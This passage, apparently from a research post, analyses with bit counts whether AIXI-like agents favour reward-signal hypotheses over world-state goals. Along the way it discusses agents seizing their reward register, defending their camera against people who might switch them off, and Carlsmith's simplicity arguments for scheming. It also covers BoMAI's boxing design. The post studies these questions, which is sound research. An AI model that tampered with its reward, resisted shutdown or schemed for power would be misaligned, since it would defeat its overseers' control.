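Most of the extra length comes from generating the world, since an address of a hundred bits or so is much shorter than a description of the laws of physics. Cohen's example is therefore a good reason to expect the third assumption to fail for a chess program, but weak evidence that the bits needed to locate the reward signal cause the failure. An agent whose job required it to understand Earth and its computers would already have described the world, so most of the gap would disappear, as Cohen expects.

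Cohen describes the chess player as believing that reward comes from winning, which he thinks is what others mean when they say it just wants to win. In his view, such an agent needs an enormous inductive bias, a built-in preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. If the agent already models the world in detail, then under the location-cost argument this bias must come solely from what it takes to specify where the reward signal sits in that model.

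### An address of 141 bits

Suppose the agent already has a detailed model of our galaxy and wants to add the hypothesis that its reward is the value in one particular memory register. An invented count can specify the register by coordinates. Choosing one of $10^{11}$ stars takes 36.5 bits, and choosing one of the Sun's 8 planets takes 3. Earth's surface has about $5.1\times10^{18}$ square centimetres, so choosing one takes 62 bits. The computer there has 64 GiB of memory, which is $2^{39}$ bits, so choosing the bit where the register begins takes another 39:

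$$36.5+3+62+39\approx 141$$

This count gives every option at each step an address of the same length, and it assumes the model already lists the stars and planets in some order. It also assumes there is only one computer above each square centimetre. In a building 100 metres tall, specifying a height to the nearest centimetre would take another 13 bits. Using Hutter's figure for all the stars that have ever existed would add 38 bits. The count also leaves out time. Specifying the second at which the agent was switched on, out of the 4.5 billion years of Earth's history, takes about 57 bits. Finally, the program needs a rule that turns voltages into a number.

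Some of these details could shorten the address. If the computer stores numbers in 32-bit blocks that always start at regular intervals, choosing a block takes 34 bits instead of 39. The figure of 141 is only a rough estimate of how many bits the coordinates take.

If the signal hypothesis needed 141 bits that the world-state hypothesis did not, the prior odds against it would be about $2.8\times10^{42}$ to 1. However, 141 bits is little room to state a goal. It is less than 18 bytes, or about 18 letters in a simple text encoding. The phrase "how good the world is" takes 168 bits in the same encoding and leaves "good" undefined. A program that had to define human welfare in terms of particles would probably be far longer than the register's address, and the prior would then favour the signal hypothesis.

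The argument does better if the agent's world model already contains the concepts that the goal needs. Suppose the model has 100,000 ready-made concepts, so that naming one takes about 17 bits. A goal built from three of them, such as reducing the total amount of suffering in the world, would take about 50 bits. It would then be 91 bits shorter than the register's address. (This ignores the bits needed to say how the concepts fit together, which could be substantial.)

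### Goals that also need an address

Most things people want from machines involve particular objects, though the goal of reducing suffering everywhere does not. Cohen's magic box is one physical object among many, so "the number on this box" also requires specifying the box's location. On Hear This Idea, he also describes what he might call the ultimate example of reinforcement learning, in which a person at a computer reports how happy they are with the world and an AI tries to improve the world by that person's standards. This goal depends on which person is at the computer. The table applies the same coordinate method to several hypotheses and counts only the bits needed to specify location.

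| Reward equals | Star | Planet | Place or person | Memory | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The value in one memory register | 36.5 | 3 | 62 | 39 | about 141 |
| The number that one camera sees | 36.5 | 3 | 62 | 0 | about 102 |
| The number on one box | 36.5 | 3 | 62 | 0 | about 102 |
| One person's satisfaction | 36.5 | 3 | 32.7 | 0 | about 72 |
| The total suffering in the world, with its sign reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

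The figure for a person assumes a population of 7 billion, as in Hutter's count. The figures for the box and the camera assume that a square centimetre is enough to identify each.

The table omits the rules for reading each number, so the 39-bit gap between the register and the box is less secure than it looks. The gap comes entirely from the memory address and, at face value, gives odds of about 550 billion to 1 in favour of the box. If the box's display forms each digit from seven bars, a list of which bars are lit for each of the ten digits takes 70 bits. A register needs a rule for binary numbers but no such list. An agent that already knows what digits look like would not need the list either, so the size of the difference depends on what the agent has learned.

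The 39 bits also disappear if the signal hypothesis refers to the camera, as Cohen's main version does. A camera near the box needs an address about as long as the box's, so both hypotheses need about 102 bits for location, plus similar rules for reading digits. (Counting the two addresses separately also ignores the part they share.) The shortest versions of the signal hypothesis have most of the weight under the universal prior, so a long address for a memory cell does little to protect the designers if the camera has a short one.

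The argument from location is therefore strong only when the goal does not name a particular object and can be stated in the bits saved by not having to locate one. A goal about one person, company or box is indexical in practice. Its designers can say "this customer" because they know which customer they mean, but a program that starts from a description of the whole world must locate that customer.

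### Coordinates or a role

The counts so far have all used coordinates, which specify a location regardless of what is there, so they can pick out a clump of dust as easily as a reward register. A hypothesis could instead specify the register by its role, as "the cell this program reads as reward". A program could then search the world model for something that fits the description, as UDASSA's locating program searches for observers.

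Suppose the model contains 1,000 machines that learn from reward, and that "cell", "program" and "reward" are among its 100,000 ready-made concepts. Naming the three concepts takes about 50 bits, and choosing one of the 1,000 machines takes 10 more, so specifying the register now takes 60 bits instead of 141. The goal of reducing suffering still takes 50, so its advantage shrinks from 91 bits to 10, or about 1,000 to 1. If the world contained only one such machine, the goal would have no advantage by this count.

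The same method can also locate the box. If the model contains only one magic box, the program can find it by its description, without coordinates. The register and the box may then both be easy to locate, and the comparison depends on how hard their roles are to describe.

A description by role can be long. The word "this" in "this program" is another indexical, and a description from the outside has to replace it. If it does so by spelling out the program's code, and the code is 10,000 bytes long, the code alone takes 80,000 bits. Coordinates would then be far shorter. Since description length depends on the shortest program, a long description by role does not lengthen the hypothesis if coordinates are available. For the same reason, the 141 bits are best read as something like an upper limit on the length of the address, subject to the items that the count leaves out.

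There may also be a way to find the program without writing out its code. In the discussion of *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a commenter proposed locating the output wire by checking which wire behaves as AIXI would, but thought this might require a description of AIXI's algorithm. The post's author replied that the description was probably unnecessary because the hypothesis is already given the agent's outputs. In AIXI's formula, programs receive the agent's actions as an input, so the actions add nothing to a program's length. A program could therefore search the world model for a machine whose outputs match the actions so far. If a trillion machines were producing unrelated outputs, about 40 bits of past actions would leave roughly one candidate, and a somewhat longer record would usually identify the right machine. The hypothesis would then need instructions for making the comparison,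 but not the machine's address or code.

Identifying the register by its role has a further advantage if the operating system moves the reward from one part of memory to another. A hypothesis that uses coordinates needs a new 39-bit address after each move, so ten moves would raise the total from 141 bits to 531, not counting the bits needed to specify when the moves happened. A description by role, such as "the cell this program reads as reward", stays the same length.

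The remaining difficulty is defining, in physical terms, what it means for a machine to read a cell as reward. If the world model contained only particles and their positions, the definition would have to cover what a computer is, what it means to run a program, and what role reward plays in that program. This could easily take more than 141 bits, though an agent that has learned to repair computers may already have most of the definition.

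## The case that a signal on the agent's own input line needs no location

A Cartesian agent does not have to search for its reward, because its designers have wired it into the agent's input. In AIXI's formalism, the percept at each step has two parts, an observation and a reward, and the reward is always in the same position. On this view, the location-cost argument fails at its first premise, because "reward is what arrives on my reward line" is a claim about the agent's input and doesn't have to specify a star, planet or memory address.

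This would reverse the earlier comparison. The goal of reducing total suffering, at about 50 bits, was 91 bits shorter than the register's address. If selecting the reward part of the percept takes 5 bits, that goal is now 45 bits longer than the signal hypothesis, and the prior odds favour the signal by about 35 trillion to 1. A goal that refers to a particular box or person would have even lower prior odds, because its description must include an address.

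### Reading a register from inside the machine

Reinforcement learning on real computers gives the Cartesian claim some support but also raises a difficulty. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns high reward. If the training hardware is part of the world the policy acts on, very different policies can do this. One changes the world as the designers intended. Others rewrite the reward function to return higher values, write a large number into the register that holds the result, or make a certain transistor misfire. Each policy targets some fact about the world, and it is unclear what it would mean for one to target "reward" itself. No single part of the computer counts as the reward channel, so "my reward line" refers to nothing definite until someone specifies which part is meant.

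Once someone has chosen a part, a preference for high reward becomes a preference about a physical object, such as one particular register holding a large number. A policy's preference could even be about a register that has no connection to the training algorithm, although nothing in training would favor such a policy. Training also cannot distinguish a policy that seizes the register and leaves the algorithm running from one that seizes it and then disconnects the algorithm, because the two behave alike until the disconnection.

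Which policy emerges depends on the strength of the training algorithm, its inductive bias and the difficulty of tampering. If the simplest successful policy is one whose goal concerns memory registers, training may well produce it. Such a policy could be simple because a program can refer to a register without specifying the computer's position in the galaxy. On a processor with 32 registers, an instruction identifies a register by a 5-bit number and always refers to the machine that executes it. Specifying the same register may therefore take 5 bits from inside the machine and 141 from outside.

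However, a neural network's inductive bias is not the universal prior, so a short description may not make a policy likely. Training also reinforces only what the current policy does, so it cannot reinforce writing to the register if no policy ever tries it, however simple that would be to describe. In a rough parallel, a person can know that electrodes in the brain would produce intense reward and still not want them, and the brain's reward system cannot reinforce an experience that the person avoids. One can also build an agent whose reward function refers to its world model, so that it pursues the modelled state of affairs rather than a value in its register.

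A more basic limitation is that the 5-bit instruction returns the number the register holds now but doesn't specify what would change it.

### What the short statement predicts

In Cohen's magic box example, the box shows 0.43 and the agent is deciding whether to hold a card with the number 1 in front of the camera. If it does, the world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.43, and the version of the signal hypothesis that refers to the camera predicts 1. "Reward is what arrives on my reward line" predicts neither, because it would be true whether 0.43 arrived, 1 arrived, or the equipment failed and 0 arrived.

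AIXI cannot use such a statement as a hypothesis, because a hypothesis has to supply the probability of each percept given the history and the next action. The most charitable repair is to read it as saying that every reward is equally likely. With 101 possible rewards, from 0.00 to 1.00, it then gives each day's reward a probability of 1/101, which amounts to a penalty of about 6.7 bits a day. Suppose a rival hypothesis uses a world model to narrow each day's number to four equally likely values, a penalty of 2 bits. Even if the rival has to pay 141 bits for an address that the empty hypothesis does without, it catches up within 31 days. (This leaves out the length of the world model, which would delay the rival further if the agent did not already have one.)

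The short statement correctly describes AIXI's objective, but that objective is the same whichever hypothesis is correct, so the statement cannot make the signal hypothesis more probable. AIXI adds up expected reward symbols under every hypothesis it considers, including the world-state hypothesis. If it were certain of that hypothesis, it would still maximize only the symbols, but it would leave the camera alone because it would expect no gain from the card.

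To predict that the card will raise the reward, a program has to represent a camera, a card and the line of sight between them, and specify that this camera supplies the agent's reward. The program therefore needs the information about location that the short statement seemed to leave out.

A defender of the Cartesian view can reply that an agent does not need a map to learn how its actions affect its reward. If its arm covers the lens and the reward drops, it can adopt a rule that mentions only actions and percepts, such as "when I make this movement and the image goes dark, reward is 0". A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* similarly suggested that designers could teach a Cartesian agent that its output only affects a tiny voltage, which sensitive sensors pick up, and that if the voltage fails, time skips forward until it returns. The agent would need to model one wire and its failures,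 but would not need a map of the surrounding world.

The reply is right that some tampering requires no physical map. An agent that once received a 1 when a card was in front of its camera could learn to put the card there again. But each such rule makes the hypothesis longer. If a rule takes 25 bits, six rules take 150, which is more than a register's full address. A world model that locates the equipment once and derives all six effects could then be shorter. The rules also cover only the kinds of interference the agent has already met, so a rule learned when an arm covered the lens would not predict what happens when someone cuts the cable.

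This limits what the reply can support. Cohen and Hutter fear an agent that would secure its camera against threats it has never experienced, including people who might switch it off. To do that, the agent needs a hypothesis that predicts how new events would affect the camera, and a list of past accidents does not provide one.

Specifying the location may still take far fewer than 141 bits. An agent that sees only through an outward-facing camera can find that camera in a mirror, or infer its position from its own shadow. If the agent's world model is centred on the room it occupies, the location need not specify a star or planet. A room measuring 10 by 10 by 3 metres contains $3\times10^8$ cubic centimetres, so picking one takes about 28 bits. Locating a box in the same room also takes fewer bits, so the signal hypothesis is not the only one that benefits.

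### An agent that cannot expect the anvil

The same missing information affects an agent's beliefs about its own survival. If AIXI ran on a physical machine and dropped an anvil on it, AIXI would stop. Critics of Cartesian induction argue that AIXI could not foresee this, because its hypotheses predict which percept comes next, and having no more percepts is not one of the possible predictions. Seeing an anvil destroy an identical machine would not help much, since AIXI's own percepts would continue and include the wreckage.

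A computable approximation does not remove the difficulty. AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and gives each a time limit $t$, takes on the order of $t\cdot2^l$ steps to choose an action. With programs of up to 1,000 bits, that is more than $10^{300}$ steps. AIXItl is also longer than $l$, so it is not among the programs it considers and cannot represent all of itself.

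A Cartesian agent such as AIXItl can represent parts of itself, including its reward circuit. If it studied its own machine, it would notice that the circuit's state predicts its reward as well as the reward sensor does. Once it found a case in which the two differed, the circuit would prove the better predictor, and the agent would have a reason to take control of it. But the agent finds the circuit as it would find any other object, and its hypothesis has to specify which object that is.

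*The Problem with AIXI* considers whether training could make up for the agent's ignorance of its own mortality. One speaker in the dialogue argues that AIXI does not know its behaviour depends on a changeable physical object that holds its memories. If a sensor were pointed at the memory cells, AIXI could predict the sensor's readings but would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt those memories. Another speaker, Xia, replies that the right rewards could correct AIXI's behaviour without changing its hypotheses. The designers could lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, or reward each step away from a volcano. Like the rules about the camera, this training could teach the agent to avoid particular dangers without giving it a general account of them.

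*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defends AIXI. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, and the paper proposes to read the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. If the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 0.9, the estimate is 0.1. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to adding a "death-state" in which the reward is always 0.

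On this reading, the agent's attitude to death depends on the range of its rewards. When rewards run from 0 to 1, death has the same value as the worst possible life. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, death has the same value as the best possible life. The paper proves that an agent that knows its true environment will then seek death.

The claim that AIXI cannot represent its own death is therefore too strong. AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, and expecting a reward of 0 forever is enough to make it avoid the anvil when rewards are positive. But it needs a reason to connect that outcome with this anvil and this machine. Its past contains no examples, because every program that predicted an earlier end has already failed. A program could predict the end correctly by modelling the machine, but it would then have to locate the hardware that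 produces the agent's percepts, just as a hypothesis about the card has to locate the camera.

### Joint AIXI

One way to make AIXI less Cartesian is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this change, which researchers had usually assumed would fail without proving it. AIXI treats its actions as inputs that each hypothesis receives from outside. In their variant, joint AIXI, a single universal prior covers the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. Write $h$ for the history so far, $a$ for the next action and $e$ for the percept that follows. Joint AIXI predicts

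$$\xi_U(e\mid h\,a)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a\,e)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}$$

and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

In joint AIXI, each action counts as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives the action "left" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. When joint AIXI considers moving left, the first hypothesis becomes nine times as probable as the second before any percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI, the choice of action would not change the weights. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action partly by what the action would indicate about its situation.

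Joint AIXI's actions do not come from its belief distribution, and they are harder to compute than any sequence its hypotheses describe. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the agent still learns to predict its percepts.

Their negative results start from a simple pattern, an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it. They adapt an earlier theorem showing that, for some such sequences, the probability the universal prior gives to the correct copy does not converge to 1. These sequences must be uncomputable. They then describe an environment with two actions, no observations, and a reward that equals the latest action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole series of rewards falls to zero.

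Ordinary AIXI's model, by contrast, always gives the series at least some fixed positive probability, because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which predicts every reward with certainty. Joint AIXI's model therefore does not dominate AIXI's, where dominating means always assigning at least a constant fraction of the other model's probability. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's model does not dominate joint AIXI's either. They also describe a mixture that dominates both. It extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis before averaging, so actions no longer shift the weights of the hypotheses.

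The positive results require normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. If the prior gives the correct bit 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.1, normalisation divides both by 0.7, and the correct bit gets about 0.86. Suppose a computable rule determines certain bits from everything before them, and a program can always tell which bits those are. The normalised probability of the correct value then converges to 1 at those positions, even if an adversary chooses all the other bits. For agents, this means that normalised joint AIXI eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never end. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, but they leave the question open.

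Normalisation has a drawback for an agent that might be destroyed. In the copying sequence, it raises the probability of the correct bit to 1, so the original shortfall must have been probability that the prior gave to neither bit. If this missing probability is the agent's estimate of its own death, the normalisation that lets joint AIXI learn also removes that estimate.

The negative results do not show that joint AIXI would perform badly in practice, because it chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequences on which its predictions fail. But nobody has proved that it behaves well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so a program can approximate that agent more and more closely. However, it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat improvements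 to itself.

Joint AIXI still doesn't need to find its reward hardware, because each percept is still an observation plus a reward, and the reward still arrives as a labelled symbol. A joint hypothesis may simulate a physical world that contains the agent's computer, but it then needs a bridge rule for the outputs as well as the inputs. An ordinary AIXI hypothesis receives the agent's actions as input and can search its world for a machine whose outputs match them, whereas a joint hypothesis has to predict the actions and so can't rely on being given them for that search.

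A joint hypothesis gains weight if locating the machine helps it predict what the agent will do. If the agent has two actions and the alternative is to guess between them, each correct prediction made with certainty gains 1 bit, so 141 of them would offset the bits needed for the address in the earlier count. This could happen for a real agent that runs a computable program. It is less clear for joint AIXI, because no hypothesis in its class can be expected to reproduce its actions exactly.

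### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to repair that last defect. Its agents form beliefs about "universes", each of which describes an agent and its environment together. A Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the correct ones if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called the grain of truth. Joint AIXI fails this condition because combining it with a computable environment may produce a universe outside its hypothesis class. The paper constructs larger classes that contain such agents, using either reflective oracles or a new device called the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

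The paper is mainly about agents that predict one another. If the agent and its environment share code, one program for both can be much shorter than two separate programs. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits, the environment takes 1,000, and a universe that contains both takes 1,100 because they share most of their code. The joint description is 900 bits shorter, so the universal prior gives it correspondingly more weight. An agent's choice can then be evidence about the choices of similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats its choice as evidence may cooperate with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to do the same.

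A joint hypothesis about the agent and its environment might shorten the description of the reward equipment if the agent's program and the software that delivers its reward share routines, because those routines need to be described only once. But sharing code shortens the description of what the equipment does, and the hypothesis may still have to specify which of many similar machines is the agent's own. Even this advantage disappears if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent. The paper proves that the embedded agent then behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that keeps the two apart.

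Treating actions as evidence can also discourage an agent from testing its reward equipment. If an agent believes that any departure from its usual policy is a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, it never departs from the policy and never finds out that it was wrong. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. An agent with such beliefs might leave its camera alone forever, or tamper with it forever, without learning whether another policy would earn more.

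Reward works as in AIXI. Each percept includes a reward from a fixed set, and a fixed code specifies which bits in the universe's output represent it. The paper also sets aside cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, and leaves safe self-modification as an open problem. Its agents consider universes that include themselves, but do not have to discover which physical events are their rewards. Labeling the reward symbol takes no extra bits because the formalism supplies the label. But a universe that predicts what a card in front of the camera will do must still contain the camera and connect it to that symbol.

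## The case that both hypotheses pay for the same location

An agent has to predict everything it receives, and reward is usually a small part of that. A robot with a camera receives an image along with its reward at every step, and each of AIXI's hypotheses must supply probabilities for both. If a hypothesis predicts the images by simulating a physical world, it needs a bridge rule that finds the robot's camera in that world, whether reward depends on the camera or on the total amount of suffering. A suffering hypothesis of this kind therefore needs the camera's address too, although the location-cost argument added an address only to the signal hypothesis.

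This reply accepts that specifying a location takes bits. It disputes only that the signal hypothesis needs bits that its rival can do without.

### What cancels

Write $M$ for the model of the physical world and $b$ for the bridge rule that turns the states of the modelled sensors into observations. Write $K(x\mid y)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when it can use $y$ for free. The two totals are then

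$$K(\text{signal hypothesis})\approx K(M)+K(b\mid M)+K(\text{signal}\mid M,b)$$

$$K(\text{world-state hypothesis})\approx K(M)+K(b\mid M)+K(\text{goal}\mid M,b)$$

Here "signal" stands for the rule that reads the reward off the equipment, and "goal" for the rule that computes it from the state of the world. Subtracting one total from the other removes the model and the bridge rule, which leaves

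$$n\approx K(\text{signal}\mid M,b)-K(\text{goal}\mid M,b)$$

Specifying the laws of physics may take 16,000 bits, as in Hutter's lower guess, and specifying the camera's location may take another hundred, but neither figure affects the difference in length between the two hypotheses.

The totals are approximate because splitting a description into parts can introduce an error that grows with the logarithm of its length. For 16,000 bits the logarithm is about 14. An error of that size hardly matters next to an address of 141 bits, but it matters a good deal if the remaining gap is itself only a few bits. (Supplying the shortest program for $M$ and $b$, in place of $M$ and $b$ themselves, reduces the error to a constant that depends on the reference machine.)

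The subtraction also assumes that the shortest versions of both hypotheses use the same model and the same bridge rule. Part of the result survives without this assumption. Take the model and bridge rule from the shortest version of the world-state hypothesis, and suppose that the model includes the reward equipment. One way to state the signal hypothesis is to keep both and replace only the rule for reward. The shortest statement of the signal hypothesis can't be longer than this one, so, apart from the small errors already mentioned,

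$$n\le K(\text{signal}\mid M,b)-K(\text{goal}\mid M,b)$$

If another model suits the signal hypothesis better, $n$ is even smaller. The third assumption in Cohen's argument fails only when $n$ is large, so an upper limit on $n$ is enough to defend it.

### The worked example again

The earlier count included the bits for specifying every object from the outside, starting with a star. Suppose instead that the bridge rule already specifies the robot's camera and the path along its cable to the block of memory where each new percept arrives. If the block has 32 fields, specifying the one that holds the reward takes 5 bits.

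We can also specify the box's location relative to the camera, as "what the camera points at". The model already specifies which way the camera faces, since it could not predict the images otherwise. Picking the relation "points at" from 100,000 ready-made concepts takes 17 bits, and picking the box from eight objects in view takes 3 more. Specifying a person in front of the camera takes 17 bits for the relation and 2 to choose among four people. As before, the table counts only the bits that pick out an object and leaves out concepts such as "number" or "satisfaction".

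| Reward equals | Bits from the outside | Bits from the agent's sensors |
|---|---:|---:|
| The value in one memory register | 141 | 5 |
| The number on one box | 102 | 20 |
| One person's satisfaction | 72 | 19 |
| The total suffering in the world, with its sign reversed | 0 | 0 |

The register took 39 bits more than the box to specify from the outside, but it takes 15 bits fewer from the sensors, which gives odds of 32,768 to 1 in favour of the signal hypothesis. A small change in the example reverses this result. If the model keeps a list of only eight objects, because those eight explain almost everything in the images, then naming the box takes 3 bits and doesn't require specifying a relation. The box then takes 2 bits fewer than the register, and the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the world-state hypothesis. All these figures are invented, and I would not rely on them even to tell which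 location takes fewer bits.

The goal of reducing suffering still takes about 50 bits for its concepts, 45 more than the register. The Cartesian count gave the same difference, but its 5 bits selected only a symbol, whereas here they select a place in a simulated world. The register hypothesis therefore also predicts the effect of a card in front of the camera. The model and the bridge rule, which the agent needed anyway, supply the physical information for that prediction.

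Arguably, even 5 bits is too many. If the bridge rule copies the whole block of memory to the output, the reward is already included, and the signal hypothesis needs no extra bits. The world-state hypothesis then needs a rule with an exception, which copies every field but one and fills that one with the number on the box. Cai's longer bridge rule had the same form, with a special clause for gray tiles to the north. On this count the signal takes 0 bits and the box takes 25, so the odds in favour of the signal rise to about 34 million to 1.

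### Cohen's reply

On Hear This Idea, Cohen gives a version of this argument as his reason for expecting the third assumption to hold. He argues that an agent that has to model computers and cameras anyway needs little extra information to represent the signal hypothesis.

By itself, his remark accounts for the complexity of the model, $K(M)$, but not for the camera's address. The bridge rule accounts for the address, because the agent's images come from one of those cameras, and an agent that predicts them with a physical model must have worked out which one.

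An earlier formulation has the same gap. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) consider the hypothesis "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". AIXI's class contains a model for this hypothesis because it contains one for every computable hypothesis. They add that the hypothesis is true and will therefore probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. Identifying "a certain computer" requires an address, but they do not estimate its length. The hypothesis has some prior weight if the address is finite, but that weight can grow only at the expense of rivals that make different predictions.

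### Pointing at something the model already contains

Once the model and the bridge rule are in place, the remaining complexity comes from pointing to one item in them. Joe Carlsmith estimates a similar complexity for neural networks in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a November 2023 report. A schemer, in his sense, is an AI that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so if training favours simple goals, it may find one among them that is simpler than the goal the designers specified. Carlsmith asks how much simpler such a goal would be.

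He begins with what it takes to store a concept at all. Suppose that a network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, devotes at most 1 per cent of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. The allowance for each is then

$$\frac{0.01\times10^{12}}{10^4}=10^6$$

A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network, by leaving honesty out of its goal.

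Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward to do well in training. Carlsmith asks instead how much complexity a goal adds once the network has a good world model, a point he takes from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and his co-authors. The goal could then be something like "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept stored elsewhere in the network. He sees no clear reason why this instruction should be longer for a complicated concept. Wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to store than pleasure does, but a network that already has both concepts may not need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi.

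Pointers would differ in length if the network kept its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simplest first. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355, which take about 4 and 17 bits to write down. He also imagines the specified goal at location 12,634 and reward at 35,364. These correspond roughly to the world-state and signal hypotheses, and the gap between them is

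$$\log_2\frac{35{,}364}{12{,}634}\approx1.5$$

or less than 3 to 1 in favour of the specified goal. Carlsmith chose the locations only for illustration, but the logarithm would keep the gap small for many other choices too.

Carlsmith gets a rough ceiling by supposing that the world model contains $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. Each can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient encoding needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a pointer to a typical concept takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. In the next part of his report, he calls the benefits of a simpler goal "fairly small, and plausibly negligible" for a network with a sophisticated world model. He compares these benefits with the extra reasoning that scheming requires. If a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to play along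 with training, the extra reasoning takes 0.1 per cent of its computation, while the goal takes 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. He suspects that other influences, such as how early the developers stop training, could swamp both effects.

Fifty parameters in a trillion may be negligible in training, but for an agent that uses the universal prior, 50 extra bits make a hypothesis about $10^{15}$ times less probable. Two parts of Carlsmith's analysis do carry over to such an agent: his decision to count only what a goal adds to a world model, and his observation that a pointer can be short even if its target is complicated. He is wary of both the database and the pointers. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language or reference machine, and a real network may not keep its goal separate from the rest of its reasoning.

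His database also contains concepts, whereas the signal hypothesis is about one particular register. A network can have a general concept of a register without specifying where its own is. If the database had an entry for every register in the galaxy, the average pointer would be about as long as the address it replaced. Pointers can be short only for the few registers that the model refers to often. An agent that uses a physical model to predict its own inputs has to refer to the registers they arrive in, so the argument from pointers is strongest when combined with the argument from the bridge rule.

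### When the hypotheses do not share a location

The clearest exception is an agent whose only input is its reward. The hypothesis that reward falls as total suffering rises then doesn't have to specify the location of any sensors, because it computes the amount of suffering from the model and outputs the result. The signal hypothesis still has to specify the location of the register, so the original comparison of 141 bits with 50 still applies. It is hard to see how an agent could learn a detailed model of the galaxy from rewards alone, but its designers might supply one.

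The chess player is an exception for another reason. It has observations, but it can predict them with a model that contains only a board. Write $M_0$ and $b_0$ for the small model and its bridge rule, and $M_1$ and $b_1$ for a model that includes the hardware. The gap becomes

$$n\approx[K(M_1)-K(M_0)]+[K(b_1\mid M_1)-K(b_0\mid M_0)]+[K(\text{signal}\mid M_1,b_1)-K(\text{goal}\mid M_0,b_0)]$$

For chess the first bracket alone may run to thousands of bits.

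Most agents with cameras soon need a larger model than this, because their equipment leaves traces in the data. Dust on the lens darkens the same few pixels in every image, and a loose cable drops frames whenever the robot turns. Suppose that modelling the camera takes 1,000 extra bits and improves the prediction of each image by a hundredth of a bit. The better predictions make up for the extra bits after 100,000 images, which a camera that takes 30 images a second produces in less than an hour. From then on, the most probable version of the world-state hypothesis also includes the camera. A chess program that receives only legal moves may never encounter such traces.

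An agent that answers email could be an intermediate case. It might predict its messages quite well from a model of people and companies, and its bridge rule might only specify "the messages sent to this mailbox". A signal hypothesis about a memory cell would then have to add the mail server and the cell. One about the rating that customers attach to each message would need neither, so it would have most of the weight under a simplicity prior.

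Designers could also keep the reward equipment away from the sensors. For example, someone could enter the reward on a keypad elsewhere in the building, and a separate cable could carry it to a computer. A bridge rule that locates the camera would then not also locate the reward. A building of 100 by 100 by 10 metres contains $10^{11}$ cubic centimetres, so specifying the computer's position relative to the camera takes 36.5 bits, and a memory address takes another 39. The total, about 76 bits, is roughly half the original figure and 26 bits more than the goal of reducing suffering requires.

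In practice the separation may achieve less than this. Both cables have to reach the agent, and if they end at the same computer, a program that has followed the camera's cable to that computer needs at most the 39-bit memory address, which is 11 bits less than the suffering goal. If the reward instead arrives at one of 10,000 other machines in a data centre, specifying the machine adds about 13 bits, and the signal hypothesis is again longer than the suffering goal, by 2 bits. Moving the keypad to another continent would not change these figures, because the hypothesis can refer to the agent's end of the cable.

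Another exception is when the model already has a short name for the goal because the goal is useful for prediction. An agent that handles complaints has to predict what customers will write next, so it will probably track how satisfied they are for that reason alone. If satisfaction is one of eight quantities the model constantly uses, specifying it takes 3 bits. The register that stores the reward may never help to predict a complaint, so it may need its full 39-bit memory address. The 36-bit difference gives odds of about 69 billion to 1 in favour of the world-state hypothesis.

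This exception is the most promising for designers, since they often want something that the agent must understand to do its job. But the same tendency can also shorten the description of the reward signal. Carlsmith points out that if things that matter during training become simpler to aim at, then both the specified goal and the reward should become simpler to aim at, because both matter throughout. For example, an agent that maintains computers would also have short names for memory registers.

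### BoMAI's prior

Designers who can't rely on an address to separate two hypotheses could change the prior. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) do this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* for an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Like AIXI, BoMAI requires far too much computation to build.

BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. It chooses its actions only to earn rewards in the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed, so BoMAI should have no use for power outside the room.

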